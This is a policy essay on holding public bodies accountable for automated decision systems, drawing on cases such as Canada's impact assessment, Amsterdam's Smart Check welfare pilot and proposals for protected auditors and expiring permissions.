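In theory, sanctioning an individual spares taxpayers the cost. People can sue American police officers personally for violating their rights, but Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that officers in 44 large jurisdictions paid about 0.02% of the more than $730 million that claimants received between 2006 and 2011. Their employers paid nearly all the rest. A law that makes officials personally liable will therefore change little if the government pays on their behalf.

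Criminal contempt would be harder to pass on to an employer, but judges are slow to use it. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the US government not to transfer a group of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, and it sent them anyway. An appeals panel told Boasberg in April 2026 to end his contempt investigation. According to Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026), the full court seemed sceptical of the government's case that September, but did not say when it would rule. Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that the government wanted him to refer only Kristi Noem, the former homeland security secretary, for contempt and end his inquiry there. This would have identified one person as responsible but left other officials' roles unexamined.

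Other judges have chosen to hold back. Balls & Strikes (2026) reports that Judge Farbiarz in New Jersey declined to hold the administration in criminal contempt for violating immigration orders, calling criminal contempt "a last resort".

Judges have more direct control over the lawyers who appear before them. Goodman and Miller (2026), in *Judge Bars DOJ Attorney from Appearing in Case*, report that in November 2026 a federal judge excluded a Justice Department lawyer from a case over a "deliberate attempt to mislead the court" and began to examine the conduct of others. Judges can enforce such a sanction without marshals and at little cost to taxpayers. It could be useful in disputes about software, where the court often relies on what the department's lawyers say. However, a lawyer may have repeated in good faith what the department told them.

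South Africa has gone further and prosecuted a minister. By 2017 its social security agency, SASSA, had failed to prepare a lawful way to pay grants to about 17 million people. The Constitutional Court appointed an inquiry into the role of the minister responsible, Bathabile Dlamini, and in 2018 ordered her to pay 20% of the campaigners' legal costs herself. In 2022 another court convicted her of lying to the inquiry and fined her R200,000, half of it suspended. Ministers elsewhere seldom face such penalties. Yet within weeks of her conviction SASSA began using the online-only grant process that a judge later found unlawful.

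## Approval before use, protected reviewers and automatic suspension

A fine or a contempt finding comes after the harm, and a public body can often withstand it. A legislature can act earlier by requiring approval before a system is used, protecting the people who examine it, or making the body's permission to use it expire.

### Why a human check is not enough

Governments often respond to concerns about software by promising that a person will make the final decision. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasize officials' discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

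The evidence is discouraging for all of them. Rules on solely automated decisions are easy to satisfy on paper. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were, and American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants. Explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. There are exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of a faulty tool's errors.

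Even a weak human check needs staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department thinks the department can no longer keep a human in the loop.

Green also objects that a human check shifts blame from senior people to the staff below them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed careless detective work. The chief had said the software was wrong 96% of the time, and senior people had chosen to use it.

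Green would require an agency to justify a system before adopting it for important decisions. The agency would first check that the use is not one the law should ban, then assess how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the software has performed in tests. Reliable software could make most of the decisions that follow clear rules. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the software is unreliable, people should decide alone. In other cases, the agency would have to show that officials decide better with the software than without it, by testing this first with volunteers and then with its own staff.

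The agency would publish this evidence and wait for approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since a 2018 ordinance. A city department must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it in public before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its response. This is a weaker check, because the agency makes the final decision and suppliers are more likely than benefit claimants to send detailed comments.

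### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must assess an automated system before they use it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. A department answers them at the start of design and again before launch, then publishes the final results.

The risk answers can total up to 169 points. If the precautions earn at least 80% of the 77 points available for them, the department takes 15% off its risk score. A final score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV.

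The safeguards depend on the system's level. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. Level I systems need no expert review or public notice.

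Suppose a system scores 95 points, or 56%, which is Level III. If the department reports enough precautions, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II, where it needs neither a human decision nor senior approval. The department answers the questions about precautions itself, though the precautions it reports may be real.

Not knowing an answer can have the same effect, because the instructions tell a department to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, so a department that could not answer 12 points' worth of them would score 83 instead of 95, and would also reach Level II. Under Green's burden of proof, an unanswered question would instead be a reason to wait.

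A tool that helps manage the employment insurance workload shows how little Level I requires. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives it 30 points. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file, but the department does not have to tell clients that it uses the tool, so some may never think to ask.

The experts who review higher-level systems are not fully external either. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* is written for departments that commission their own reviews, and the directive lets them hire a contractor. Compliance was also slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early press report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself.

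The questionnaire is still useful because it makes officials think about appeals and data quality while they can change the design, and it gives outsiders signed answers to compare with what happened later.

### The European and American rules

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk AI, including systems that judge eligibility for essential benefits. The body must describe who the system could harm, how staff will supervise it, and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body sends the results to a regulator but does not need the regulator's approval.

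The Act originally applied this duty from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems until December 2027 at the latest. A reluctant body could also look for a supplier willing to say its product only does preparatory work and so is not high-risk. The Act limits this by always treating a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

American agencies have a stricter rule on paper. An April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget gave them a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. These include testing before launch, monitoring and human oversight, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

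The memo also allows agencies several exceptions. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. These conditions are useful, but the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and is likely to favor a waiver when their own success depends on the system.

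Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. An agency could keep extending a pilot, or let it become routine, as HMRC did with its Child Benefit search.

Agencies can also avoid the practices by deciding that a use is not high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*, 2026). A month later an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026).

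### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam followed most of the advice on responsible AI but still ended up with a system it could not defend. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that used 15 characteristics of applicants to select welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's consultations on using AI to check welfare applications for fraud. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included benefit recipients, did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the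 experiment, arguing that checking every applicant this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It had no power to stop the project, and the city went ahead.

In the first tests, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap nearly disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

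In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications with real problems. The bias also returned, in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an outside analysis of the model, found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch applicants now fared worse than foreign ones. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023.

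An approval based only on the earlier tests would probably have let Smart Check through. Any approval should therefore be provisional until the system has handled new cases, and should cover only the version the body tested. Such an approval would not have covered HMRC's rollout, because HMRC dropped the payroll check after its pilot.

Whoever gives the approval also has to set the standard beforehand, because a body that can choose its measure after seeing the results can usually find a flattering one. In one test of Amsterdam's first model, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and against Dutch applicants by the second.

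The Amsterdam case is weaker evidence of how reluctant bodies would behave. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city handed over its code and documents at once because it was confident it had designed a fair system. It had also watched other Dutch governments suffer for discriminatory software, and Groot Wassink said critics would rightly have attacked him for continuing the project. A city with less to fear might have granted the extra year of testing that the project's manager wanted.

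Stopping the software did not make the process fair, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who had also been more likely to flag women and Dutch people wrongly. The city promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. A review limited to software would not detect this bias, so a reviewer should compare a new system with what it replaces.

### Reviewers who are hard to remove

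A reviewer needs better protection than a notice period, because a president could dismiss America's inspectors general by email. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, has most of the usual safeguards. The appointment lasts ten years and cannot be renewed, so the auditor has no reason to please ministers to win a second term. The prime minister can nominate someone only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who by convention belongs to the opposition. Removing the auditor requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. A parliamentary commission, not the Treasury, examines the office's budget, and the office's auditors have a legal right of access to departments' documents.

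These protections help to explain how the office could publish such a critical account of HMRC.

Governments have found ways around each safeguard. In 2011 Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority, which ended the commissioner's six-year term early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law, but by then less than six months of the original term remained. A law that fixes a reviewer's term should therefore cover what happens if the legislature reorganises the office.

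A reviewer's funding is just as hard to protect. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, draws its funds from the central bank instead of asking Congress for them each year. In February 2025 its acting head, whom the president had chosen, told the central bank that the bureau would not take its next payment. Secure funding does little to protect a reviewer if the government can appoint a head who declines to collect it. Requiring the parties to agree on appointments makes this less likely, though it can leave a post vacant for years if they disagree. The law can reduce that risk by keeping the old reviewer in office until a successor arrives.

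The best evidence that a reviewer's independence matters comes from private industry. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers rechecked some of the readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, but it is a good reason not to let Canadian departments choose their own experts.

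A reviewer also needs access to the data that does not depend on the body's goodwill. European privacy law stopped Amsterdam from giving journalists its records of individual applicants, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests that such arrangements could make public algorithms auditable without breaching privacy. It also admits that the city could have supplied false numbers, although it saw no sign of this, and that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. A public auditor could avoid relying on the body's figures by drawing its own random samples and running the tests itself on the body's computers.

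### Permission that runs out

Under most of these arrangements, a public body that does nothing can keep using its system. The data match goes on saving money while an audit is late, so the body has a reason to delay. A legislature can reverse this incentive by making permission to use a system expire unless the system has a current audit.

The US Paperwork Reduction Act already works this way for government forms. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people normally needs OMB's approval, which lasts three years at most. If a form does not display a valid approval number, the agency cannot penalise anyone for failing to complete it. A person who relies on this rule only has to show that the number is missing, not that the form is unfair or badly designed.

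A similar law for automated systems could bar officials from stopping or reducing a payment because of a system's output unless an independent auditor has approved that version of the system within, say, the past two years. A claimant could then win by showing that the approval was out of date, which a judge who knew nothing about software could decide in a few minutes.

Suppose a data match saves £5 million a month and its next audit is likely to go badly. A department that delays the audit by a year keeps another £60 million of savings if the system can run until the audit is finished, but loses that £60 million if permission expires on the audit's due date.

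Under the rule, only the power to suspend, reduce or recover payments should lapse, because the same software may also pay claimants. Officials could still investigate someone on other evidence.

A reluctant body might claim that an official, not the software, made the decision. The law could prevent this by covering everyone the system selected, whatever an official did afterwards. The body might also withhold information from the auditor and then complain that the audit was late through no fault of its own. A single short extension, available only to bodies that handed over their files on time, would protect honest bodies without rewarding the others.

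A department could also argue that its duty to recover overpayments comes from an older statute. American courts have accepted similar reasoning in refusing to let people use the Paperwork Reduction Act as an excuse for not filing tax returns, because Congress itself created the duty to file. The new law would have to say plainly that it takes priority over older statutes.

OMB is part of the executive, so it is not an external reviewer of federal agencies. British surveillance law goes further. A warrant for bulk interception expires after six months unless a minister renews it and a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) approves the renewal. If intelligence agencies can work with an expiry date, a benefits department probably can too. But neither example shows that expiry improves decisions, and renewal can become a formality.

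### Payment without a claim

Compensation puts little pressure on a public body if people have to claim it, because few will. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that telephone and broadband customers received compensation in only about one in seven cases of slow repairs, late installations or missed appointments. Since 2019 the largest companies have paid a set amount automatically under a scheme that Ofcom approved. A benefits department could do the same, since it already has claimants' bank details and knows which suspensions it later reversed. Australia's repayments after Robodebt show that a department can identify very large numbers of people it wronged.

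But a department that must pay whenever it reverses a suspension has a reason not to reverse it. The scheme would therefore need an independent reviewer to check a random sample of the suspensions the department upheld, and a penalty if too many were wrong. Making the department pay for each week of delay would also be sensible, because admitting a mistake early would then be cheaper than defending it.

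Automatic payment works badly for harms without an obvious price, such as a wrongful police stop or a refused visa. It works better for a late benefit, because the amount and the length of the delay are known.

### Contracts and tamper-evident logs

A government can settle a supplier's secrecy claims in the contract. Canada's directive requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside parties examine it "as necessary". The government decides when outside examination is necessary, so a department can still object to it even though the supplier cannot.

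American contracts give the government similar rights. According to National Law Review, agencies must be able to monitor and evaluate an AI system regularly. A further clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can ask contractors for their testing methods and evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content". A policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, thought that some of the wording still allowed officials to coerce suppliers. The government could use such access to put political pressure on a company without ever checking whether benefit decisions are right. A contract should therefore name the auditor or ombudsman as someone who can demand access directly.

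Reviewers need records because access to today's software may not show what ran last year, but agencies do not always have to keep them. In August 2026 the US National Archives said that an agency's use of AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*).

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a record that an agency could not alter unnoticed when it uses language models to help score research grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to the model, but a rejected applicant may suspect that the agency used different rules.

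The method relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the contents. The agency would first publish hashes of its approved model, scoring rules and instructions. When an application arrived, the system would record its hash, remove hidden text that might manipulate the model, and record the hash of the cleaned version. The model would then run in a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's operator cannot read. The chip would sign a statement of what it had loaded, the result and the time. All of this would go into a log where any later deletion or change would show.

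An auditor could then compare the signed statement with the published hashes, without needing to see the model. A match would show that the approved model had scored the application the person sent and that nobody had changed the score afterwards.

The log cannot show that the score was fair, because a biased model would also leave a perfect record. Bicakci also points out that an agency that controls the list of approved hashes has a conflict of interest, and prefers that an independent body hold it. The paper describes a design but does not measure how much it would slow a real system.

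Simpler technology provides much of the benefit. If HMRC and the Home Office had both logged a hash of the approved search settings, a routine comparison would have shown on the first day that the Home Office was searching too long a period. But it would not have shown that staff had stopped checking payroll records unless the log also covered the manual steps.

### The designs compared

| Design | See | Judge | Order a change | Impose a consequence |
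|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green's public approval | Written case and test results | An elected body, or the agency after public comments | An elected body can refuse a new system | None after approval |
| Canada's assessment | Published answers | The department, with a hired expert at higher levels | The Treasury Board can refuse at Level IV | Left to the Treasury Board |
| US minimum practices | Summaries of waivers | The agency's own AI officer | The agency must stop a use that fails | Little beyond reporting to OMB |
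| Protected auditor | Files and data across the system | The auditor | Recommends only | Publicity |
| Expiring permission | Whatever the auditor needs for a certificate | The auditor | Suspensions of payments stop automatically | Lost savings |
| Automatic payment | Count of reversed decisions | A reviewer who checks a sample | None | Money for the people harmed |
| Contract terms and logs | Software and a record of what ran | None | None | The supplier may be in breach |

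A protected auditor and an expiring permission work well together. Because the permission expires, a department can't ignore the auditor, and the auditor's protection stops the department from finding a friendly one to sign the certificate. Contract terms and logs then make the audit cheaper, and automatic payment compensates people whom the system harms between audits.

### Delay, cost and gaming

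A three-month audit delays the savings from a useful system, but the loss is usually smaller than it looks because a department can often recover overpayments later. During the wait, the department can also test the software on new applications without acting on the results, while staff decide the cases as before. Amsterdam tested its first model this way, but rechecked the corrected one on old cases before putting it into live use.

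Review is cheap for a large system. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000, about 1.5% of the yearly saving it hoped for. The city estimated that the whole project cost roughly another €500,000, most of which it would have spent on development anyway. A small council might have no such savings to offset the cost of an audit, so it makes sense to exempt minor systems or let councils that use the same product share one audit.

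Gaming is a more serious problem. Every design in the table depends on a boundary, such as the one between high-impact and other uses, and the body has a reason to place its systems on the side with fewer requirements. The Canadian and American rules both leave most of that classification to the body. A protected reviewer could classify the systems instead, or could reclassify a random selection each year. Reviewers would make mistakes too, but they would gain nothing from putting a system in the wrong category.

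### Democratic control and the need for a willing legislature

Elected politicians often have little control over a government's automated decision systems, so giving an unelected auditor the power to stop one may be less undemocratic than it seems. Amsterdam's city councillors learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to start, after officials had worked on it for years. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" instead of being asked to vote.

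A legislature could keep final authority by allowing itself to override the refusal of a certificate for a limited time, by public vote. Canada's constitution similarly lets legislatures override certain rights for up to five years, after which the override expires unless the legislature passes it again. Quebec renewed the override for its religious symbols law in 2024, so expiry does not guarantee that a legislature will change its mind, but politicians have to defend the policy in public again to renew it.

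The hardest objection is that the legislature must want such a law. Politicians who expect to lose office have some reason to want one, especially for watchlists and police systems. For benefit systems, a better opportunity may come when a department asks for something. HMRC needed a legal route to the Home Office's travel data, and a board considered the pilot before the full rollout. Parliament could attach an expiry date and an independent audit to the next request of that kind. The department would then have to weigh the burden of the audit against going without the data.

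A later government could repeal the condition or extend the deadline each time it approached. Either would require a public act, which is harder to do quietly than delaying an audit or leaving a post unfilled.
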